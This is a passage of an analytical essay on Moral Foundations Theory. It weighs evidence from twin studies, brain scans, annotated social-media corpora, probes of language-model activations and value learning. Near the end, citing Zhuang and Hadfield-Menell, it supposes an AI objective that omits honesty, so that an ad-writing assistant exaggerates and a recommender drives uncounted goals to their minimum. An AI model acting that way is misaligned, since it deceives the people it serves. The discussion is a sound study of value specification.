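If b is larger than d, earlier politics predicts changes in moral concerns better than earlier moral concerns predict changes in politics. Hatemi and colleagues found consistent evidence that political attitudes are stable, and "some evidence" that these attitudes predict foundations better than foundations predict them. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim.

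Poor measurement can also produce this pattern. Suppose that loyalty and conservatism correlate at 0.6, that neither changes over time, and that neither affects the other. Researchers measure conservatism perfectly but loyalty with a reliability of only 0.532. The earlier loyalty score then predicts the later one imperfectly, and earlier conservatism improves the prediction because it correlates with true loyalty. With all scores standardized, b is about 0.25 and d is zero, which wrongly suggests that politics drives morality.

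If the reliability of the loyalty score rises to 0.739, the average for the full MFQ, b falls only to 0.18. Longer questionnaires therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it, so researchers also have to estimate the measurement error and correct for it. Hatemi and colleagues say they accounted for earlier objections about measurement and found no sign that the choice of questionnaire explained the results, which makes their conclusion more credible than the 2017 study's. Even so, a third influence could affect both scores. Someone who joins a conservative church might change their vote first and their views on chastity a year later, without the first change causing the second.

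Haidt also disputes the prediction that changes in foundations should show up as changes in ideology. He argues that a person who becomes more compassionate after travelling in a poor country need not switch parties, because a party is also a social identity shared with family and friends. This is plausible, but it means the theory makes no clear prediction about small changes, so a panel study could test it only with large changes, which are presumably rare.

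An experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher decides who gets a political prompt. Ciuk (2018), in *Assessing the contextual stability of moral foundations*, found that partisan and ideological cues shifted people's scores on the foundations, and that cues about the opposing group had particularly strong effects. Ciuk concludes that even small changes in political context change people's scores. For instance, a liberal who has just been reminded of conservatives might rate obedience as less relevant than she otherwise would.

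So politics can influence answers about morality. But people's answers can shift briefly while their moral concerns last, just as people may report being more patriotic during a World Cup. The experiment also did not test whether moral concerns influence politics, and the influence could easily run both ways.

### What twins can reveal

Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences found between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, a simple estimate of heritability is

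heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If purity scores correlated at 0.50 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins, estimated heritability would be 0.40, meaning that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores in that population. Shared upbringing would account for another 10%, and everything else, including measurement error, for the remaining 50%. The heritability estimate would be too high if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their moral views.

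Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, so it is an imperfect test of whether a mechanism is innate. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is low because most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness. An innate sense of fairness that hardly varied could also have low heritability. High heritability doesn't show that an attitude is innate either, because differences in a learned attitude can be partly genetic if they depend on temperament.

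The evidence for the foundations has been mixed. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) reanalysed the MFQ data and deliberately made choices that favoured the theory, such as ignoring the five-factor structure and removing questions on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical twins. The highest heritability estimates were still only 0.12 to 0.14 for the ten-question version and 0.23 to 0.24 for the 20-question version, and models without any genetic influence fit just as well. However, the estimates nearly doubled with the better questionnaire, as Haidt's objection would lead one to expect.

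In the same paper, responses to moral dilemmas showed significant and consistent evidence of heritability. Twin studies can therefore detect genetic influences on moral judgments, at least with some measures.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the foundations. They combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total, and modelled the concerns behind the answers instead of using raw scores. Random error lowers the heritability of a raw score, so a concern with a true heritability of 0.60 would appear to have a heritability of only about 0.32 (0.60 × 0.532) on a scale as unreliable as the two-question one, which has a reliability of 0.532.

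The model allows genes to affect the individualizing factor, the binding factor, a general moral factor, and each foundation separately. The separate effects distinguish five heritable foundations from two. If one identical twin's loyalty score predicted the other twin's authority score as well as it predicted the other twin's loyalty score, the same genes would probably be affecting both foundations, and the model would not need separate genetic effects for each.

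| Part of the model | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Individualizing factor | 49% |
| Binding factor | 66% |
| General moral factor | 40% |

The evidence for separate genetic influences was weaker. Zakharin and Bates's abstract lists such influences on care, fairness and purity, but they say in their discussion that three of the five were not significant, which would leave only two. They had not expected this, and suggest that people may learn distinctions such as that between loyalty and authority, or that the short questionnaires in both studies were not sensitive enough to detect the difference.

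The twin evidence therefore favours the two broad groups over the list of five, as some of the factor analyses did. The general factor is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey questions, which genes could also influence.

Other moral views are heritable too. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes research by Bates on two parts of utilitarian thinking, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being. Concern for everyone's well-being was 58% heritable and willingness to cause harm for the greater good was 42% heritable, with largely independent genetic influences. If separate heritability were the test for a distinct moral kind, these two might have to be listed before loyalty and authority. Haidt expected foundations to be heritable because almost every aspect of personality is. If that is the reason,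 their heritability is only weak evidence for this particular theory.

### Reading moral categories from brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing many neurons. In a traditional analysis, researchers look for regions that are more active on average during one task than during another.

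Two tasks can produce the same average but different patterns. In this made-up example, a region has only two voxels.

| Story | Voxel A | Voxel B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care violation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Purity violation | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The averages do not distinguish the stories, but comparing the two voxels shows which story the person was reading. Multivariate pattern analysis does this with hundreds or thousands of voxels. Researchers train a program called a classifier on the patterns from some of the scans, then use it to predict the category of the others. With five equally common categories, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the classifier reliably does better, the patterns contain some information about the categories.

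In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of moral violations and breaches of ordinary social norms. Compared with breaches of social norms, moral violations engaged regions that people also use to think about others' beliefs and intentions. This overlap fits theories in which moral judgments share a common process, such as Gray's. But the patterns of activity also differed for each foundation and were spread widely across the cortex, which fits the view that the foundations are distinct. The responses also varied with participants' political orientation.

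The second result is weaker evidence for separate moral mechanisms than it may seem, because a classifier can use any consistent difference between the stories. Purity stories tend to mention sex, bodies and food, while authority stories mention parents, teachers and bosses, so a reader may picture a body in one case and a classroom in the other. Researchers could probably also distinguish stories set in kitchens from stories set in offices, even if the brain has no separate mechanism for either setting.

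The classifier also has to answer in the categories it learned. If researchers label the stories with five foundations, it will look for five patterns, and with the seven types of the cooperation theory it would look for seven. It might succeed both times. The circle of moral concerns described earlier has no natural divisions, but a classifier could still distinguish stories written for five separate points on it. (The same caution applies to researchers who decode foundations from the internal activity of language models.)

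Information that a researcher can read from brain activity may also play no part in the person's moral judgment. Regions that process the imagery in two stories could respond differently to each story, even if a single process elsewhere determined how wrong each act seemed.

A better test would keep the foundation but change the topic. Researchers could train a classifier to distinguish purity from care in brain activity, using purity stories about forbidden food, then test it on purity stories about sex. If its accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, which is chance with two categories, it had probably learned to recognize food. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the two kinds of purity story would share something that the care stories lacked. That could still be disgust or strangeness, so the researchers would also need care stories that were just as disgusting and strange. To find out whether the brain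 activity matters for judgment, they would have to disrupt it and see whether judgments of purity violations changed while judgments of other wrongs did not.

### How the foundations do on the four tests

| Test | Result so far | Confidence | More decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Unclear; scores change, but partly because of poor measurement | Low | The full MFQ-2, given several times to the same people over many years |
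| Separate heritable influence | The two broad groups pass, but most of the five foundations have not clearly done so | Moderate for the groups, low for the five | Larger twin samples with the full questionnaire |
| Priority over politics | Not passed; political cues change scores, and politics may predict foundations better than the reverse | Moderate that politics affects scores, low on which influence is stronger | Experiments that change moral concerns and then track political views |
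| Distinct brain activity | Passed only in the sense that researchers can tell the categories apart | Moderate for distinct patterns, low for distinct mechanisms | Classifiers that work across different topics within a foundation |

The first three tests depend on questionnaires, and Haidt concedes that many MFQ items measure attitudes built on the foundations rather than the foundations themselves. The theory could therefore survive poor results on all three tests. But a supporter who defends it this way cannot also cite good results from the same questions as evidence of innate mechanisms.

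## Evidence from text and language models

If people have distinct kinds of moral concern, these should show up in what they write. Most text also has an advantage over a questionnaire, because nobody wrote it to fit a theory. But someone still has to sort the passages by moral concern, and researchers have usually used the foundations as the categories.

### Word lists and trained readers

The oldest method is to count words. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, published with the 2009 study of liberals and conservatives, lists words for each foundation, so that "cruel" counts towards care. *MoralStrength* (2019) has a list about three times as long. Counting is quick, but it treats "fair" the same way whether it describes a trial or the weather. It also misses moral statements that contain no moral words, such as "We don't eat pork in this house."

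For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues trained 13 students to label 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including the Black Lives Matter movement and the 2016 US election. At least three students read each tweet. They could mark any of ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations (such as loyalty and betrayal), or label the tweet nonmoral.

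Because moral tweets are rare, a program selected the tweets for each topic instead of sampling them at random. It picked the 500 closest in meaning to a few seed words for each virtue and vice, plus 500 others that were not close to them. A tweet about a moral concern missing from the theory could get in only by chance. As with the questionnaires, the theory shaped the material before anyone looked for structure in it.

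Agreement between the readers was often low. The usual measure is kappa, the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the largest possible excess. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Virtue / vice | Black Lives Matter | 2016 election | #MeToo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.35 |
| Fairness / cheating | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.33 / 0.36 |
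| Loyalty / betrayal | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.18 |
| Authority / subversion | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.17 |
| Purity / degradation | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.28 |

Kappa can be low for rare labels even when readers usually agree, so Hoover and colleagues also give an adjusted figure, which is 0.91 for purity in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Together the two figures imply that a pair of readers agreed about purity roughly 95% of the time, nearly always that it was absent. When one reader marked purity, another did too only about 30% of the time, compared with about 68% for loyalty in the same tweets.

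Some of the disagreement comes from the readers themselves. Ten of the 13 students leaned liberal, and they scored low on purity in the MFQ. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, reanalysed the corpus and found the lowest agreement for authority, loyalty and purity. A program that learned each reader's habits predicted individual labels much better than one that ignored them, with the largest gain for purity. So the readers were not simply careless, but differed in consistent ways. (Different groups of readers worked on different tweets, so knowing the reader may also have given the program a hint about the topic.)

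The categories may also have no clear boundaries, or the tweets may just be too short. Low agreement can't show which explanation is right. It doesn't refute the theory, since doctors can disagree about an X-ray of a bone that really is broken. But it makes labelled text a weak tool for finding where one foundation stops and the next begins. High agreement would not have settled the matter, because the students had learned the five categories from a coding guide. Hoover and colleagues warn that pressing readers to agree can inflate agreement, and *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), a similar collection of Reddit comments, repeats the warning.

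Much of this disagreement disappears when researchers combine the labels. Hoover and colleagues count a foundation as present if at least half of a tweet's readers marked it. Most of the election tweets had four readers, and about 61% of the labels on those with an even number of readers were ties. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counts a foundation if even one reader marked it. If one of three readers sees fairness in a tweet and the others see only harm, the tweet is about fairness under the second rule but not under the first. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) lists several later collections that use the same foundations, so any fault in the categories carries over to them.

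### Searching for the foundations inside language models

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside seven such models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, to see whether they distinguish the five foundations. They studied two versions of each model, a base version trained to predict text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests.

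A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. To find a direction for care, Yu and colleagues took the average point for about 200 short scenarios about care and subtracted the average point for scenarios about breaches of ordinary social norms:

care direction = average of care scenarios − average of social-norm scenarios

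Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for care and (1, 2) for social norms. The difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of one. A new text at (4, 7) would score 4 on care, and a text at (0, 7) would score 0.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, comments about each of the five foundations tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than comments from the comparison group, so the distinctions were present before any instruction tuning. Further training sharpened the distinction for care in the smaller Llama model and for purity in the Mistral model, but weakened all five distinctions in the smallest Qwen model.

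The separation was modest, though. For authority, the foundation with the clearest separation, a randomly chosen authority comment scored higher than one from the comparison group about 61% of the time in the median base model. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. These figures come from the best layer for each foundation, chosen from the layers where the scores were in the right order. In the smaller Llama base model, the scores were in the wrong order in a third of the layers on average.

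Yu and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not tell when in training the directions appear. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied smaller models, including one with copies saved early in training. In that model, the relations between the foundation directions emerged well before its internal numbers became most useful for telling moral sentences from neutral ones.

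To look for finer structure, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, programs that express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. The autoencoders were trained without moral labels. Yu and colleagues picked the ten features closest to each foundation's direction. Another language model then described the web passages that activated those features most, and human experts checked the descriptions.

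Some features are plausible parts of a foundation. In one Llama model, care included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Other features look more like topics than moral concerns. One authority feature responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one fairness feature responded to discussions of the strength of a study's evidence. The search produced no confident match for loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of web documents they sampled.

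While a model answered the MFQ-2, they also added a multiple of a foundation's direction to the model's internal activations, up to 20% of the activations' usual size. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. The largest addition moved the smaller instruction-tuned Llama model's score by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Adding the directions of the ten finer features usually had a larger effect. Adding the main directions lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the interventions did not simply break the models.

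This is better evidence than a scan that only records activity, because it shows that changing the directions changes the answers. But almost any smooth system responds in proportion to a small enough push, and Yu and colleagues chose the layer where each foundation responded most strongly in the right direction. Some random directions might pass the same test. To establish that each foundation can be changed separately, they would also need to show, for example, that pushing towards care leaves scores on authority mostly unchanged.

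Yu and colleagues also pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire based on a different theory of values. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. Moral foundations theory also predicts that the models would describe their politics as more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 did.

### Whether this bears on human morality

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models separate moral content into several dimensions, and that this supports theories with several foundations over Gray's theory of harm. Elsewhere in the paper, they rightly caution that the relations they found between foundations do not directly test the theory as an account of human minds.

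The five foundations were not clearly separate in the models. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and purity stood apart in 12. Yu and colleagues summarize this as three groups: care; fairness, loyalty and authority; and purity. These groups also do not match the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations.

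Even the separation Yu and colleagues found could come from their method. They started with five labels, so they were bound to get five directions. Their scenarios also left out cases that might fall between foundations. The language model that wrote them had to describe emotional harm without authority roles or conflicts between groups, in the published example of its instructions. When testing the directions, they kept only comments with a single, confident label. Both choices could make the foundations look more distinct than they are in ordinary text.

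The directions also provide little evidence about harm. Under Gray's theory, people can still tell incest from assault, so a model that can tell them apart is not evidence against the theory. When researchers subtract one foundation's average from another's, they also remove whatever the two have in common, which could include harm.

Another difficulty is that training text probably includes books and articles about Moral Foundations Theory, and perhaps its questionnaires, so a model could have learned from psychologists that obedience and tradition belong together. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before 2004, when Haidt and Joseph published their first list.

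Even without such contamination, a pattern in language need not match a pattern in minds. The model may only be distinguishing topics, as a classifier may do with brain scans. The interventions don't remove this problem, because if an intervention makes a model more likely to produce language about compassion, we would expect the model to agree more with statements praising compassion.

### The control that would help

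As a control, researchers could repeat the search after sorting the same wrongs by where they happen, such as at home, at work, in a shop, on the street or online. If these arbitrary categories produced directions that were as distinct and as good at changing answers, the original result would not be evidence for the foundations in particular. Researchers could also try a rival moral list, such as the seven types from the cooperation theory, and see which list better separates new texts.

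The most informative version of this analysis would use no labels. Autoencoders already find features without labels, but Yu and colleagues then selected the features closest to the theory's directions. They could instead take every feature that responds to moral text, group those that are active together, and only then check whether the groups resemble the foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson has run part of this control. The study found directions for six foundations, including liberty, from pairs of moral and neutral sentences, and did the same for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.26 for the foundations and 0.013 for the non-moral concepts.

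The foundations therefore have something in common that the other concepts lack. If all six share one component equally, a cosine of 0.26 means that this component makes up 26% of each direction's squared length. The component might be moral concern, perceived harm or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, emotional intensity.

The 0.013 figure matters more for the claim about separate foundations. The non-moral concepts were even more distinct from one another than the foundations were, so a search like this finds distinct directions for ordinary topics too, and finding them is not a sign of moral kinds.

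Reblitz-Richardson also found no evidence that the foundations form individualizing and binding groups. That test was weak, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10. The most consistent pair was care and purity, whereas Yu and colleagues found that purity was usually separate from the other foundations. Which foundations are close together seems to depend on the models, the sentences or the method. There appears to be no published search that uses a rival moral list or no labels at all, and Yu and colleagues say they don't know how their directions relate to other theories.

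### Asking models about their values

Other researchers treat language models as survey respondents. In 2024 Abdulhai and colleagues studied the moral foundations of language models, and according to Yu and colleagues' review, larger models came closer to human moral and political values. But the review also cites studies in which models' answers varied too little, their abstract principles did not match their judgments of particular cases, and their moral arguments changed to suit the apparent identity of the person asking.

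A model's average scores on the foundations may be useful for comparing models, but they don't show which concerns group together in people. Collecting a thousand answers from one model also can't replace surveying that many people.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a method called a Q-sort, which forces respondents to set priorities. They gave 35 people from 22 countries a set of 140 moral statements, such as that family members have a special duty to support one another. Each person had to sort the statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number in each:

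| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Participants can't rank everything at the top, so a habit of agreeing, which may distort the MFQ and MFQ-2, has no effect here. Ordinary factor analysis groups questions that people answer alike. Zheng and colleagues instead correlated each person's whole ranking with everyone else's to find groups of people with similar priorities. They found three viewpoints, which they called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5).

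These three viewpoints are compatible with the five foundations. If people had five kinds of concern but usually weighed them in one of three ways, a Q-sort would find three viewpoints. The statements also covered the foundations unevenly. Zheng and colleagues tagged 75 statements with fairness and 71 with care, but only 13 with purity, so a viewpoint centred on purity had little chance of appearing. Each statement had about 1.7 foundation tags on average. Moral statements often touch several foundations when researchers don't filter out those that do, although Zheng and colleagues assigned the tags partly by a standard scheme.

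Twelve language models then ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings. Zheng and colleagues compared how the statements were arranged relative to one another in the human and model results. On two measures where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.37 and 0.18, and several scored close to zero. The first measure rotates one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible, so even unrelated arrangements tend to score a little above zero.

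A serious weakness of this comparison is that the human arrangement reflects differences between people, while each model's arrangement reflects differences between repeated runs of the same model. We have no particular reason to expect random variation between runs to resemble disagreement between people. Two of the Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no variation to analyse.

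Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, correlating each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was only 0.14, and the highest was 0.33. When they reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Yu and colleagues suggest using language models as testbeds for studying human moral thinking, but a model whose rankings change this much with the wording of the instructions would be a poor testbed.

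## What a learner gains or loses by assuming foundations

Someone building a learner could assume the five foundations even without good evidence that they exist in the mind, because a false assumption can still improve predictions. Whether it does depends on how wrong the assumption is and how much data the learner has.

The learner sees some of a person's judgments and has to predict the rest, most of which the person will never express. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. He calls predicting such values the value generalization problem, and it grows as a system becomes more capable. A program that picks the next song needs to know only a person's taste in music, but one that could cause new kinds of catastrophe has to predict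 what people would think of events that have never happened.

### Why behaviour is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns. The reward function gives how much a person wants each outcome. The planner is everything that turns those wants into actions, including mistakes and biases. A learner sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward function and planner could produce. Here are some pairs that fit a family that never buys pork.

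| What the family wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid pork | Sensibly |
| Nothing at all | It leaves out pork whatever it wants |
| To eat pork | It always does the opposite of what it wants |

More shopping records would not help, because all three pairs predict the same purchases. Choosing the simplest pair would not reliably pick out the sensible one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The pair in which the family wants nothing needs little more than a list of what the family does. A realistic pair has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this argument for the complexity of realistic pairs is informal. But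 even if the sensible pair were simple, reversing both its wants and its planner would add almost nothing to the program, so the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

They conclude that observation alone cannot give a learner the assumptions it needs about people's wants or errors. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they presumably share some such assumptions.

A list of foundations is such an assumption, but it constrains only what people want. It rules out a family that wants nothing. If it includes a dislike of impurity, it also rules out a family that wants impurity but always fails to achieve it. But if a family that usually avoids pork buys ham one week, a learner can't tell from the list whether they changed their minds, misread the label or had a guest. Asking people directly doesn't solve this, because they may agree with every statement or give answers that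 make them look good.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. They found that very mild errors in the assumed planner, which links rewards to behaviour, can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. A builder with a correct list of foundations but a slightly wrong planner could therefore still infer the wrong values.

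### The trade-off in numbers

The harm from assuming the wrong foundations is easier to see if the only errors are random. Suppose a learner describes every act by 30 considerations, such as physical pain, a broken promise or forbidden food, and a person's rating of the act is a weighted sum of these plus noise with variance σ². The learner could estimate 30 separate weights. Or it could assume five foundations of six considerations each and use one weight per foundation, which leaves five weights to estimate.

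Excess error is the average squared error that remains after subtracting the noise, which no learner could predict. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that with d weights and many more than d examples, the excess error of ordinary least squares is about σ²d/n, where n is the number of examples. If the assumed structure is wrong, this formula measures the error relative to the best predictor with that structure, so we have to add the error of that best predictor, b²:

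30 separate weights: 30σ²/n

five foundations: 5σ²/n + b²

This example uses σ² = 1 and b² = 0.05. If the considerations vary independently with variance 1, b² is the sum of the squared gaps between each true weight and the average weight in its foundation, so a typical gap is about 0.04.

The two errors are equal when 25/n = 0.05, which gives n = 500, where both are 0.06. With only 100 judgments, the false assumption reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.10. With 3,000 judgments it hurts, because the error with separate weights is 0.01, while the error with five foundations can never fall below 0.05. The simple formula somewhat understates the benefit of assuming foundations when data are scarce. Under Mourtada's more precise result for normally distributed considerations, the error of separate weights at 100 judgments is 0.43, and the break-even point is about 530.

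Few people will ever give a shopping assistant 500 moral judgments, so an assistant learning about one user from scratch may do better for years with slightly wrong foundations than with none. For a company that trains a model on millions of judgments, the same assumption would limit accuracy with no benefit. The break-even point depends heavily on b², whose size for real moral judgments is unknown. If b² were 0.01, the foundations would help up to 2,500 judgments.

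Asking better questions does not remove the lower limit on error set by a wrong assumption about how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who chose between patients needing a kidney. In some simulations, people followed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks on the patients, while the learner assumed they used a weighted sum. At best, the learner found the best weighted sum, which still predicted their choices rather badly. When the mismatch was large, choosing the most informative questions worked no better than choosing at random.

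### Letting the data override the assumption

The builder does not have to choose between five weights and 30. With a soft prior, the learner starts by expecting the considerations within a foundation to have similar weights, but lets them drift apart as evidence accumulates. When the data suggest a gap between a weight and its foundation's average, the learner accepts only a fraction of it:

fraction accepted = g / (g + σ²/n)

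Here g is the squared size the learner expects a gap to have, which is 0.05/25 = 0.002 in this example. We divide by 25 because fixing the five averages leaves only 25 of the 30 gaps free to vary. The learner's estimate of a gap is 17% of the apparent gap after 100 judgments, 50% after 500 and 86% after 3,000.

| Judgments | 30 separate weights | Five fixed foundations | Soft prior |
|---|---|---|---|
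| 100 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| 250 | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.053 |
| 500 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| 3,000 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The soft prior has the lowest error in every row, but this assumes the builder guessed the size of the gaps correctly. If the builder trusted the foundations too much and set g at a tenth of its proper value, the error would be 0.052 at 500 judgments and 0.022 at 3,000. The second figure is more than twice the error of separate weights. Even then, the error would keep falling towards zero with more data, which it cannot do with fixed foundations.

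Other fields have had similar results. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fitted data with a simple curve, a very flexible curve, and a flexible curve with a penalty for complexity. The penalized curve was at least as good as the others at every data size. Wilson also describes work on predicting the properties of molecules, where a soft preference for symmetry worked about as well as building the symmetry in. When the symmetry in the data was only approximate, the soft preference worked much better.

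Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied a soft prior to judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. Their model assumed that the weights each respondent gives to considerations such as being old or being a doctor lie near the group's average. It used eight judgments from each person to predict five more. Its predictions improved as the group grew, whereas those of a model that treated respondents as unrelated did not. But Kim and colleagues fixed the list of considerations in advance.

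A learner can also revise its categories. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a model that inferred categories of medical terms from the relations between them, such as which things cause which, without being given category labels. A similar model of moral judgment could start with the five foundations and split loyalty to country from loyalty to family if people's judgments required it.

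A soft prior has two limits. When the data contain almost no evidence about a consideration, the learner relies on the foundations, so a wrong list of foundations does the most harm in unfamiliar cases. The learner also can't give weight to a consideration that the builder left out of the 30, however much data it has.

### If the foundations are real kinds

If each foundation is one kind of concern and its six considerations deserve equal weight, b² is zero. A learner with five weights then needs a sixth as much data as one with 30 weights, for example 100 judgments instead of 600.

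Predictions about new cases would also be more reliable. Suppose a company starts selling pork grown from cells, without killing a pig. The assistant can expect the family to accept it if they avoid pork out of care for animals, but if they avoid pork because they consider it impure, the assistant should expect them to refuse, or at least ask them first. It could predict this without having seen anyone react to the product, provided that reactions to impurity share a common mechanism. It would still need local knowledge, because a mechanism for purity does not determine which foods a religion forbids.

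Named categories can also help people correct a system's account of their values, whether or not the categories are real kinds. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that systems that learn rewards from human feedback generally do not link those rewards to particular values. An assistant that used named categories could tell the family that it had attributed their avoidance of pork to concern for animals, and they could correct it.

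### If the structure came from the questions

If the foundations reflect how researchers wrote their questions, some moral concerns will be missing. Honesty, for example, has no foundation of its own. A system that only predicts opinions would make some mistakes about lying, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the danger is greater for a system that pursues goals.

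One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the system counts only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero. It will end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. A site that started with 3 of each counted item and 6.4 of each uncounted one would drop from 18.8 to 14.1.

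Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if such a system settles into a final state, everything its objective leaves out will be at its minimum. Their proof assumes that the goals compete for the same resources and that the system pushes its objective as far as it can. An assistant that wrote advertisements for a user's old furniture might meet these conditions. If its objective had no category for honesty, it would exaggerate whenever this helped with any goal the objective included. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that letting people revise the objective as they see results can prevent the loss, at least in theory.

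Built-in categories can also do well in familiar cases and fail in new ones, because b² is an average over the cases in the data. A new technology, for example, might make one consideration ten times its usual size. In the earlier example, a typical gap of 0.04 in that consideration's weight would then add about 0.17 to the squared error. Separate weights learned from 3,000 judgments would add only about 0.03. A builder who tested the system only on ordinary cases would not notice this difference.

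The learner may also reproduce the questionnaire's categories. If it assumes five foundations, the most efficient questions place a user on five scales, and the answers rarely reveal a sixth concern. Keswani and colleagues note that data gathered this way depend on the model that chose the questions. A builder could reduce the problem by reserving some questions for topics the foundations don't cover well, such as need, or by letting users describe objections in their own words.

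### Values that everyone shares

Factor analysis misses values that people agree on. Suppose three people judge acts by the pain they cause and by whether they insult the flag.

| Person | Weight on pain | Weight on insulting the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 |
| Chen | 3 | 2 |

All three give pain the same weight, and it is the largest weight each of them gives, so a factor analysis of the weights would find only a factor for the flag. Researchers often drop questions that nearly everyone answers alike, and some questions were cut from the MFQ-2 because their answers were lopsided. Dropping such questions makes sense for a questionnaire about how people differ, but for a system that acts on people's behalf, it removes the most important information, because a mistake about a shared value affects everyone.

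A factor model also records average answers, so a high average wrongness rating for cruelty would still show that people condemn it. But a builder might keep only the factor scores as a summary of human values and discard the averages. Even the averages cover only the questions researchers ask, and researchers seldom ask about things that everyone takes for granted.

A learner can avoid this blind spot by comparing acts instead of people. Ana objects more to painful acts than to harmless ones, so the learner could recover her weight of 3 from her ratings alone.

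### Combining scores from different groups

A learner with little data on each person has a reason to pool data from many countries. If the questionnaire lacks scalar invariance across those countries, pooling can introduce an error that more data will not remove.

Suppose that concern for purity has the same distribution in two countries, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. People in the second country agree more readily with the questions, which adds 1 to all their purity scores. The learner wants to predict how strongly people object to hidden gelatin in sweets, and in both countries the strength of the objection equals the person's concern. With equal numbers of people from each country, the best single formula is

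predicted objection = 0.8 × (score − 0.5)

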